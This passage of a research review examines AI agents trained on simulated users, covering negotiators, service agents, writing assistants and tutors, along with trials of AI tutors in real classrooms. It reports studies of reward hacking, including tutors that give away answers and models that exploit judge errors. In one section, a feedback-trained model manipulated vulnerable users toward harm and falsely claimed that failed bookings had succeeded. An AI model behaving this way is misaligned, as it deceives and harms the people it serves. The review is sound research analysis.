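Lin and colleagues also tested whether a negotiator that scored higher against the programs than the programs scored against each other would also score higher with people than people scored with each other. The results for programs and people matched in 10 of 11 comparisons, which included a third negotiator and a game about trading coloured chips. In the exception, QOAgent as employer scored 98 points above the programs' average but 6 below people's. The researchers claim only this kind of qualitative match and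 recommend testing negotiators against the programs before testing them with people. None of the negotiators had trained against the student programs, so the study doesn't show whether the results would still match after such training.

Later studies give reasons for caution. *Evaluating the applicability of peer-designed agents for mechanism evaluation* compared 31 such programs with 150 people in an online price-search task and found that how closely the programs matched people varied between settings. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014), in *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?*, found that writing an agent improved its author's own strategy. A student's program may therefore play like someone who has thought hard about the game rather than like an ordinary player. But a collection of programs can capture variety that a single imitation model may lack. Mash, Lin and Sarne, in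 *Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People*, give the example of an agent that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, whose best offer depends on how the lowest acceptable offer varies across a population.

### Why some gains survived

The structure of the game can't fully explain why training helped in only some experiments. Lewis et al., He et al. and Liao et al. all trained agents on the item game with the same selfish reward, but only Liao et al. found a large gain with people. Splitting each score into the share of games that ended in a deal and the points per deal shows where the results diverged.

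| Training | Deals with people, before and after | Points per deal, before and after | Overall score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 76.5%, 67.3% | 6.2, 6.4 | 4.7, 4.3 |
| He and colleagues, agent that chooses moves | 67%, 38% | 7.8, 8.7 | 5.2, 3.3 |
| Liao and colleagues, mixed objective | 13.3%, 76.5% | 6.0, 6.4 | 0.8, 4.9 |

Points per deal rose somewhat in every case. The large differences are in how often people agreed to a deal. GPT-3.5 closed so few deals at first that learning to complete the game mattered more than any other change. The other agents could already close most deals, so their main way to raise the reward was to demand more, and their simulated opponents accepted high demands more readily than people did.

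The training partner may also matter. A fixed imitation model keeps giving in however often the agent repeats itself. In self-play, a stubborn agent meets an equally stubborn copy, both score 0, and Liao and colleagues' method discards the game. But their starting model was also much weaker, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the training partner from that of the starting model. Pay also differed. Liao and colleagues' workers earned 20 cents per point in the mixed game, which gave them more reason to accept a poor deal.

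Structure matters more in Diplomacy, where agents trained from scratch through self-play beat top players in the two-player game but developed incompatible conventions in the seven-player one. Bargaining over hats requires few conventions beyond ordinary English and the rules for entering a deal. The main difficulty is that the other side can refuse. An agent learns how much it can demand from people only if its training partner refuses about as readily as they do.

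This is a concern for newer negotiators, because better models have less to gain from learning the rules. Without training on the item game, GPT-4 scored 4.3 in self-play, compared with 0.4 for GPT-3.5. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026 moved from naive bargaining to persuasion and eventually earned more than twice the reward of leading general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. It also did well against hostile sellers and against stronger sellers it had not faced in training.

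Those results come from bargaining with other language models, whereas Lewis, He and Liao and their colleagues tested their agents with people. Testing an agent against unfamiliar programs can expose a private convention, as testing with GPT-4 did for the agent that entered its opponent's share. It is less likely to expose a weakness common to many language models, such as giving in to persistence. A buyer that captures twice as much per deal gains nothing overall if people close half as many deals with it. In He and colleagues' Craigslist experiment, training cut the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal by almost three quarters.

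## Assistants and service agents trained on simulated users

A customer booking a flight wants the agent to succeed, so an agent that helps people has less reason than a negotiator to wear its counterpart down. But it can still exploit its simulator. Developers can check for this inexpensively with cross-simulator testing, which means training an agent on one simulator and scoring it with another.

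### Flight-booking agents and three simulators

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues applied this check to agents that had to obtain and confirm four details of a flight. They built versions of three early simulators, by Eckert, Levin and Pietquin, from the same recorded dialogues between people and booking systems. Only Pietquin's kept track of the user's goal. In the tests, an agent earned 25 points for obtaining each detail and another 25 for confirming it, and lost a point for every action.

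The agent trained on Eckert's simulator scored 129.9 with that simulator but 62.9 with Pietquin's. The first score had looked like a clear improvement on the 108.2 that the best of four hand-written systems scored with people. Agents trained on the two better simulators still did well with Eckert's.

The failing agent often repeated a detail back to the user, as in "You're flying to London", without asking anything. Eckert's simulator replied to such remarks, but Pietquin's often stayed silent, especially when the detail was right. The agent then lost points on every turn it spent waiting for a confirmation.

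Testing the agents across simulators missed another problem. All three agents opened by asking for all four details at once, while the hand-written systems asked for 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time. Schatzmann and colleagues expected that real callers would often be misunderstood or hang up when asked so much at once, but none of the simulators reproduced these failures.

The researchers also compared each agent's strategy with the recorded dialogues. Dialogues tended to score higher when the system had acted more like the agent trained on Pietquin's simulator, with a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.16 for the agent trained on Eckert's. This ranks the two agents in the expected order without new tests on people. But none of the recorded systems used the agents' strategies, so the recordings are weak evidence about how callers would react to four questions at once.

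### Six simulators and a test with people

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) also tested their agents with people. They trained six agents to find and book restaurants, each on a different simulator. Hand-written rules chose the user's next move in three of the simulators, and a model trained on recorded dialogues chose it in the other three. Each simulator took its sentences from templates, from earlier human users or from a neural network.

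One hundred crowd workers then tried each agent and said whether it had solved their problem, with half credit for a partial solution. The table's third column gives each agent's average success with the five simulators it had not trained on.

| Training simulator | Success with that simulator | Success with the other five | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
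| Rules, human sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, neural network | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, human sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Learned, neural network | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

An agent's success with the simulator it was trained with had almost no correlation with its success with people (Spearman −0.09), while its success with the other five simulators correlated strongly (0.83). Six agents are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the differences between them could be due to chance, but the gap between the two correlations is large.

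Cross-simulator testing predicted the agents' success rates much less accurately. The three agents trained on learned simulators succeeded only 20% to 36% of the time with rule-based simulated users, but people gave them scores of 61% to 82%.

Shi and colleagues attributed the weakness of these three agents to a lack of practice with users who asked whether there was another restaurant. Real users asked this, but the learned simulators mostly followed the common paths in the recorded dialogues and seldom did. The rule-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking it.

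Ten volunteers also read simulated dialogues and rated the simulators. They gave the learned simulator with templates the highest overall rating, 4.74 out of 5, but the agent trained on it ranked fifth when tested with people. The rule-based simulator with a neural network got 3.36, but the agent trained on it practically tied for first.

All the agents that people tried were trained on simulators, so the experiment shows that the choice of simulator matters, but not how much the agents gained from training.

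### Service agents built on language models

Few newer service agents trained on simulated customers seem to have been tested with people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes one such test. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a language model, Gemma 4 31B, on successful simulated conversations from *τ²-bench*'s shop and airline tasks. One copy was trained only on conversations with the standard simulated customers. The other was also trained on conversations with customers who had added personas, such as a distracted commuter or someone wary of sharing personal data.

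An automated search wrote and revised the program that generates these personas. It kept versions whose conversations resembled those of Zhou and colleagues' human participants and covered a similar range of behaviour. In a blind test, annotators judged 80.4% of the resulting customers to be human, almost the same as for real people, compared with 46.5% of the standard simulated customers.

Thirty-six people then had 239 conversations with the two agents:

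| Measure | Standard customers only | With added personas |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Customer thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per conversation | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The paper reports a 23% improvement in task success relative to the lower rate, which is a difference of about 7 percentage points. If each agent had about 120 conversations, a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. When the researchers compared conversations on the same tasks, the odds of success were about twice as high with the second agent, so an uneven mix of tasks may have hidden part of its advantage.

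The human participants did not try the model without this training, so the experiment can't show whether training on simulated customers helped. A language model also suggested what participants might say next, and the software revealed the facts of their case gradually. This kept them from pasting everything into the first message, but it may also have made them behave more like the simulated customers.

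Even testing service agents with simulators they weren't trained on can give unstable results. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained the same small model on *τ²-bench* shop tasks with either a 20-billion-parameter or a 120-billion-parameter model as the customer. After four passes through the tasks, each agent did better than the other with the customer it had trained on, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, both agents succeeded 44.1% of the time with the larger customer, and the agent trained with that customer outperformed the other with the smaller customer. The researchers trained each agent only once and tested it on 34 tasks, so chance may explain much of the change, and a single comparison could easily lead a developer to pick the wrong simulator.

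People can also be more helpful than a simulator. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with one language model as the user and tested them with another. Five computer science PhD students also played the user in two of the tasks. The agents tended to score higher with the students, who sometimes gave hints despite instructions not to reveal the answers.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

The clearest reported gain with people comes from a writing assistant in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025). Training usually rewards each reply on its own, which favors an immediate draft over a question that would lead to a better draft later. Wu, Galley and colleagues wanted to correct this.

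Their method gives a reply credit for the conversation that comes after it. The assistant writes a reply, and GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, continues the conversation with it for up to two more turns. The software does this three times and averages the scores of the three conversations. Each score is

task success + interactivity − length penalty

When the task is to write a document, success is measured by the document's similarity to the simulated user's target text. A language-model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1, and the length penalty increases with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the continuations after an immediate draft score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and those after a question about tone score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The draft then receives a reward of 0.5 and the question receives 0.8, so training makes the question more likely.

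Wu and colleagues compared the trained assistant with the model they started from, Llama 3.1 8B, and with that same model when told to ask clarifying questions. In simulated document writing, the original model scored 32.2 for similarity to the target text, the instructed model 35.0 and the best-rated trained version 36.8. Interactivity scores rose much more, from 46 to 62 to 92 out of 100.

In the human study, 201 crowd workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. They first made notes on their topic to form a rough idea of what they wanted. Among those who used the trained assistant, 56.9% gave their document a top rating of 9 to 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. The difference of 17.6 percentage points matches the 17.6% increase in satisfaction that the paper's summary reports. People also spent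 10.4% less time with the trained assistant than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the instructed one, which often asked unnecessary questions.

The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people. With groups that small, a difference of 17.6 points would arise by chance 5% to 6% of the time, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from simulated users. The assistant's early training used conversations in which GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the assistant's replies, so it may have improved partly by imitating GPT-4o. In simulation, rewarding replies for their expected effect on the rest of the conversation worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply, but the researchers did not repeat that comparison with people.

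Suh and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' protocol and found no gain with people when assistants were trained on a prompted simulator. Their experiment isolates the simulator's effect better because their assistants differed only in the simulator used for training. But their participants saw two replies at each turn and continued from the better one, so a bad reply from one assistant could not spoil the rest of the conversation. Wu and colleagues' participants stayed with one assistant throughout, which is closer to normal use. The two studies also used different models and rewards, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

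Better prompts may recover part of the benefit of a trained user model. Suh and colleagues also had their assistants write the next reply in real conversations, and language models judged the replies. The assistant trained on the simplest prompted simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting the simulated conversations with real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and assigning personas brought it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the trained user model won 68.4% of the time, or 75.0% when that user model was built on a larger language model. Using a larger language model for the prompted simulator made no clear difference.

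### Judge errors and simulator errors

In Suh and colleagues' cross-simulator results, training an assistant with the simplest prompted simulator raised its score with that simulator by 20 points, from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Its score with a trained user model not used in its training rose by 12 points, from 60.9 to 72.9. Yet people did not prefer the trained assistant to the untrained one.

The human study covered only writing, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that the same two language models judged the conversations during training and in the cross-simulator test. If the assistant had learned to write in a way that those judges overrate, its score would rise with any simulator.

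To separate the two errors, people can rate the simulated conversations as well as real ones. The total error in a simulated score is then the sum of two parts:

judge's error = judge's rating of simulated conversations − people's rating of the same conversations

simulator's error = people's rating of simulated conversations − people's rating of real conversations

Changing the simulator does not correct the judge's error. A database check like the one in *τ-bench* avoids that error because it does not need a judge to interpret the conversation.

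*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides data on the judge's error. The researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to pursue private goals in social situations, such as persuading a friend to come on a trip. GPT-4 rated how fully each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and they trained the model on conversations with high ratings. Some were between copies of GPT-4, and others were the model's own. GPT-4 and human raters then scored the same 28 conversations for each version of the model.

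| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

When GPT-4 rated the conversations, training on both kinds of conversation raised the model's score by 2.46 points and nearly closed its gap with GPT-4. When people rated them, the gain was 1.40 points, which chance could just barely explain, and the model remained almost a point behind GPT-4. Both sets of ratings cover the same conversations, so the simulated partner can't be the reason the difference between them grew. GPT-4's rating error grew because training selected for high ratings from GPT-4.

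A general preference for GPT-4's style doesn't fully explain this, since GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by only 0.64 points. The fine-tuned models must have picked up something else that GPT-4 overrated.

GPT-3.5 played the partner in every conversation, so the simulator's error remains unknown. Readers of the transcripts could tell whether the simulated friend had agreed to the trip, but not whether a real friend would have.

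### Users who reward bad advice

Behaviour that earns approval from simulated users can also earn it from real people and still harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, these users sought support with a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave sensible feedback, but 2% were "gameable", meaning they approved when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour.

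The model learned to encourage the 2% of users who were gameable and kept giving the others appropriate advice, so it gained approval from the first group without losing any from the second. It distinguished the groups by their background descriptions, which portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The result held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

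In another setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

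A conventional evaluation could easily miss the targeted behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A human trial could miss it too. If 2% of people were gameable, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about 30% of the time.

Williams and colleagues did not test the model on people, because deploying it repeatedly to collect feedback would have been costly and possibly unethical. They decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward bad advice or act on it. It does show that a model trained this way can learn to identify a small group of users who do, and to treat them differently from everyone else. If no real users respond this way, the model has merely exploited a flaw in its simulator, but if some do, the simulator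 is accurate about them and they will approve of the bad advice too.

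## Tutors trained or selected on simulated students

A tutor succeeds if the student can later do alone what they couldn't do before. A simulated student whose weights are fixed can't learn in this way, because a lesson affects its answers only while the transcript is in its input. Developers therefore reward tutors for something easier to measure, usually whether the simulated student answers correctly during the conversation or just after it.

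### Rewarding the tutor when the student solves the problem

The most direct reward is the change in the student's success rate from before a lesson to after it. If a student model solves a problem in two of eight attempts before the lesson and six of eight after, the gain is 50 percentage points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report this gain when they test their tutors, but their training reward uses only the success rate after the conversation. Leaving out the starting score makes no difference in their method, because the algorithm only compares conversations about the same problem, which all have the same starting score.

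As a formula, the main part of their reward is

share of correct answers − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, 0 if none does)

where λ is the size of the penalty. A language model judges each conversation four times, twice for giving the answer away and twice for helpfulness.

Whether the tutor scores higher by giving the answer away depends on λ and on how often the judges detect it. Suppose the student always answers correctly once told the answer, and the judges detect a share d of these conversations. Giving the answer away then earns an average reward of 1 − dλ. If λ is 0.5 and the judges detect every case, the average is 0.5, so the tutor scores higher by giving the answer away whenever acceptable hints would succeed less than half the time. If λ is 1.5, the average falls to −0.5, which is worse than teaching nothing. But if the judges detect only half of the cases, the average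 rises to 0.25, and the tutor again scores higher by giving the answer away on the hardest problems, where acceptable hints would succeed less than a quarter of the time.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, as a tutor on roughly 2,000 maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the student. They tested the tutor on 500 other problems. A model that had not been used in training judged whether the tutor had revealed the solution, and another model scored the quality of the teaching.

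| Tutor | Gain in student's success | Solution given away | Teaching quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 points | 35.2% | 1.5 |
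| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, built for tutoring | 4.3 points | 0.9% | 6.8 |

A school choosing a tutor from this table by student gain would pick the one that gives away nearly every solution, while a school choosing by teaching quality would pick LearnLM, whose students gained least. The best λ depends on how much a pupil loses by being told the answer, which the simulation can't measure because the student model loses nothing when it is told.

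### When the answer is in the transcript

The student model still has the whole conversation in its input during the final test, so if the tutor has stated the answer, the student can copy it. A person could also copy the answer without learning anything, so this exploit depends on the test as well as on the simulated student.

With no penalty, the student's success rate rose from about 22% to about 58%. It probably rose no further because the tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, often got the answer wrong. Before training, it could solve only 66% of such problems. When a tutor gives away nine solutions in ten, the reward mostly measures how often the tutor can solve the problem.

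The penalty brought the tutor's behavior closer to teaching. With a λ of 1.5, the tutor gave away the solution in 5.4% of conversations, which can account for at most 5.4 points of the 21.2-point gain. At least 15.8 points came from conversations the judge accepted, so hints must have helped the student model.

A judge may still accept a conversation in which the tutor solves most of the problem. During training, the judge's instructions were to reject a full answer in the first message or all the key steps in a single message, but to allow gradual correction and clarification. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage more broadly, to include decisive calculations and hints so narrow that the learner no longer constructs the key step.

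One of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' own examples of good teaching would fail that definition. The problem describes someone who means to square a number but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number was 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor, trained with a λ of 0.75, says the answer would have been 81, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and then asks for the answer. The student replies "81", and the tutor congratulates it on working this out on its own. The student seems to have copied the tutor's mistake. If 81 had been right, this exchange would have counted as a solved problem.

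Hiding the transcript during the final test wouldn't help, because a static student would then do no better than before the lesson, however good the tutor was. A more useful test would keep the transcript but set a different problem that needs the same method, so that copying the old answer wouldn't work. This still wouldn't measure what a pupil remembers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned, and that they have not validated their method with real students.

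Their simulated student was also told to collaborate with the teacher, but some pupils will press for the solution. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated student does this over several turns. Such a test can expose leaks that a cooperative student wouldn't provoke, but a tutor could pass it by refusing to help at all.

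### Rewarding the next correct reply

Tutors can also earn a reward for each message. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected four possible tutor messages for each point in a conversation, one from a human tutor and three from language models. A student model predicted how likely the student's next reply was to be correct, and GPT-4o rated the message against a list of teaching principles. The score was

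λ × predicted chance of a correct reply + (1 − λ) × teaching rating

with both parts between 0 and 1 and λ usually set to 0.5. Here λ is the weight on correct replies, so a higher value means less emphasis on teaching principles. When two messages differed by more than 0.1, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to favor the better one.

A student model predicted a 65% chance of a correct reply to the trained tutor's messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's and 45% for human tutors'. The same student model had helped choose the tutor's training examples, so this result shows only that the tutor did well with the simulator used to train it. The tutor's teaching rating was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

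The student model is also two steps removed from real pupils. The conversations come from MathDial, in which crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. Given one correct and one incorrect reply from these conversations, the student model assigns the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time, so it is fairly good at predicting how GPT-3.5 replies as a student.

A tutor can raise this reward by asking easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has confused her income with her profit. The human tutor points out that Chloe had to buy the strawberries and tells the student to try again, which gives a predicted 33% chance of a correct reply. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total, which gives a predicted 59% chance. The trained tutor asks, "how much is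 $50 divided by 2?", which gives a predicted 84% chance.

GPT-4o gave full marks for teaching to both the trained tutor's message and its own, so their overall scores are 0.92 and 0.795 respectively. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, and the trained tutor leaves more of the work to the student than GPT-4o does. But a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor's questions were usually more demanding than simple arithmetic, but their reward would not stop a tutor from asking a long series of trivial questions. A test at the end of the conversation could prevent this, as long as the transcript didn't contain the answer.

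Two university students checked 50 points in the conversations without knowing who had written each message. They ranked the trained tutor's messages as more likely to get a correct reply than GPT-4o's or the human tutors', and the difference was statistically significant. But their rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06 between the two of them and averaged 0.08 between them and the student model. This is weak support for the reward, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues have less, since they relied on automatic judges. Neither study tested a tutor with pupils.

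### A chess tutor and a student built from real games

*StudentSim* built its simulated student by training a small language model on positions and moves from 100 real players on the chess site Lichess. To train a tutor, the researchers replayed a player's bad move, had the tutor comment on it, and let the simulated student choose again. The tutor's reward depended on how much better the second move was, according to a chess engine.

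Eight competitive players then rated the advice of three tutors in 74 assessments:

| Tutor's training | Free of misleading errors | Guidance, 1 to 5 | Personalization, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Student trained on real games | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The paper attributes the improvement to the trained student, but the reward in the last row also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for following the intended teaching style. The reward based on GPT-5.4 had neither. These additions directly target accuracy and personalization, where the lead is largest. On guidance, the lead over the GPT-5.4 version is only 0.23 points.

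The real data also don't cover reactions to advice, so the simulated player imitates real players only in its first moves. A language model wrote the advice in the training examples, and the "student" always responded with the engine's recommended move. The simulated players corrected 91% of their mistakes after advice, but there is no record of how often the real players would have.

### Teaching policies that failed in classrooms

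Before language models, most research on learned teaching policies concerned which exercise or lesson should come next. The student model was usually a small set of equations fitted to pupils' past answers. Developers could use it to compare policies with little effort before trying one in a school.

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) warns that testing on simulated students can overestimate how well new teaching methods work. In one case study, of a fractions tutor for fourth and fifth graders, policies that adapted to each pupil did better in simulation than a simple fixed policy, but an experiment found no significant difference between them. Every simulated pupil had completed 40 problems. In the classroom, pupils completed about 48 under the fixed policy and 28 or fewer under the others, because the fixed policy used quicker exercises.

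The paper proposes testing each policy on several student models that make different assumptions. The results form a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each student model. As in cross-simulator testing of service agents, a policy that performs best on only one model may be exploiting that model's errors.

The fractions team then used the method to choose a policy for a new experiment with 220 pupils. The policy gave the quickest problems first and skipped those whose skills a pupil seemed to have mastered. The student models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by between 0.31 and 2.23 points, and most predicted at least 1. Pupils taught with the new policy averaged 7.97, and the others averaged 8.12. The new-policy group improved slightly more from their first test, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but the difference was not significant.

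The student models all relied on the mistaken assumption that each problem would take as long as it had in earlier records, so comparing the models could not reveal the mistake. In those records, pupils had often reached the quick problems after a lot of practice. When the same problems came first, pupils took much longer over them. The pupils in the new experiment also differed from those in the records.

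### Where learned policies did help

Some teaching policies based on student models have clearly worked. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson used one to teach German vocabulary. The model treated each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and a temporarily learned word could be forgotten. The program chose the word most likely to become permanently learned if practised next. Compared with students given words in random order, students taught by the program did 108% better, and students who chose their own words did 53% better.

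By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 experiments that compared learned policies with other ways of ordering lessons for real learners. In just over half, a learned policy beat every alternative. This happened most often with vocabulary and similar lists (11 of 14 experiments), and never with interconnected material, like the topics in a maths course.

Vocabulary learning is easier to simulate than maths learning because learning one word has little effect on learning another, and because psychologists have good models of forgetting. Teaching policies based on a simpler model that left out forgetting did not help. A student model for maths has to represent how each topic affects the others, which takes far more data to estimate.

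The number of successes also overstates how useful these policies are. In 24 experiments, a learned policy helped students in general or only weaker students. In 17 of these, the researchers compared it only with random ordering or with other policies that had no record of working well.

### Learning from pupils instead

Some developers use data from real students instead of simulated ones. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar et al., 2025) used data from a million students to work out which hint or other help to offer after a wrong answer to each question. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu et al.) used existing records to estimate how new policies would perform, without assuming that any one student model was right. In a later trial with 2,000 students, the policies estimated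 to be best earned 32% more reward than random and expert-designed policies, though the reward measured progress through a game rather than learning.

Even with real data, choosing a reward is still a problem. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) rewards only right answers, with more points for harder exercises. If a pupil solves exercises worth 1, 3 and 5 points with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, the average rewards are 0.9, 1.8 and 1.0, so the policy picks the 3-point exercise. This finds exercises that are hard but manageable, but the paper acknowledges that the reward does not directly measure learning.

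*Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that used a story to teach children aged about 9 to 12 to calculate volume. When a child wrote to the story's guide, a reinforcement learning policy chose whether to reply with a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley face. The researchers used simulated children to choose settings such as the size of the neural network, but trained the policy itself with real children.

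The reward was mainly the number of questions on an eight-question test that the child newly got right, with a large penalty if the child quit. It did not subtract questions the child newly got wrong, so the tutor could gain a point even when the child's total score stayed the same.

The policy learned more slowly from real children than the simulation had predicted. In simulation, a couple of hundred children were enough to learn a small policy, but with real children the policy was still unstable after 28 updates, each based on ten children. Ruan and colleagues suspect that changes in recruitment were partly responsible, since new groups of children started with different levels of knowledge.

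In this first study, 258 children who used the guide improved by an average of 0.84 points, compared with 0.44 for 68 children who did the same maths without the story or the guide. The researchers then froze the policy and tested it on a more diverse group. The 17 children with the guide improved by 0.70 points, while the scores of the 18 without it fell by 0.22 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

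Children who started with the lowest scores seemed to benefit most, improving by more than 2 points in both studies. But only seven such children used the guide in the second study, and their advantage over the control group was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Even a clear advantage would not have shown that the learned policy was responsible, because the control group also lacked the story and any help from a guide. A comparison with a guide that chose its replies at random would have isolated the policy's effect.

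## Randomized trials of language-model tutors with real students

Ordinary usage records can't show whether a tutor works, because the students who choose to use it may be more motivated, or further behind, than those who don't. A randomized trial assigns the tutor by chance, so the groups are alike on average at the start. If their later scores differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be something that only one group received. But if the tutored group also gets an extra hour of maths a week, the trial measures the combined effect of the tutor and the extra hour.

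The key measure is a test students take without the tutor, since a score earned with the tutor's help partly reflects the tutor's contribution. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. An effect of 0.2 SD would lift an average student to about the 58th percentile.

### Practice scores and an unaided exam

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared practice scores with later exam scores among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. During four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised with a chat interface to GPT-4. A second group used a version with guardrails that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only the usual materials. All three groups then took the exam without AI.

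| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with guardrails | 127% more | No detectable difference |

A developer who rewarded chatbots for students' practice scores would correctly rank the guarded chatbot above the open one. But the developer would also rank the open chatbot far above no chatbot, although it left students worse at doing maths alone.

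*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that the guarded group's result suggests, but does not prove, that better design can prevent the harm. It is also unclear why a tutor that more than doubled success in practice didn't raise exam scores. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

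*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with 354 participants. Of these, 191 worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The 191 participants who had GPT-5 did worse on these than the 163 who had worked without AI throughout.

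Open access to a chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD) on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD) a week later.

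How students used the chatbot may explain the different results. In the chat logs, 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them. Students who had it do the work got higher marks on their essays than students without AI, but this advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. Students chose how to use the chatbot, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

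### Tutors that talked to students directly

Trials of tutors that message students directly have produced very different results, partly because they compare the tutor with different things. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a physics class at Harvard. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot.

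Three larger trials followed in 2026. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI tutors on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice site, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested NUMI, practice software with a built-in AI tutor, in the same school district.

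| Trial | Students | Compared with | Length | Effect on a test without the tutor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 undergraduates | Active-learning class | Two lessons | Roughly double the gain |
| De Simone and colleagues | 1,328 assigned, 759 tested | No extra lessons | Six weeks | 0.24 SD in English (0.10 to 0.37) |
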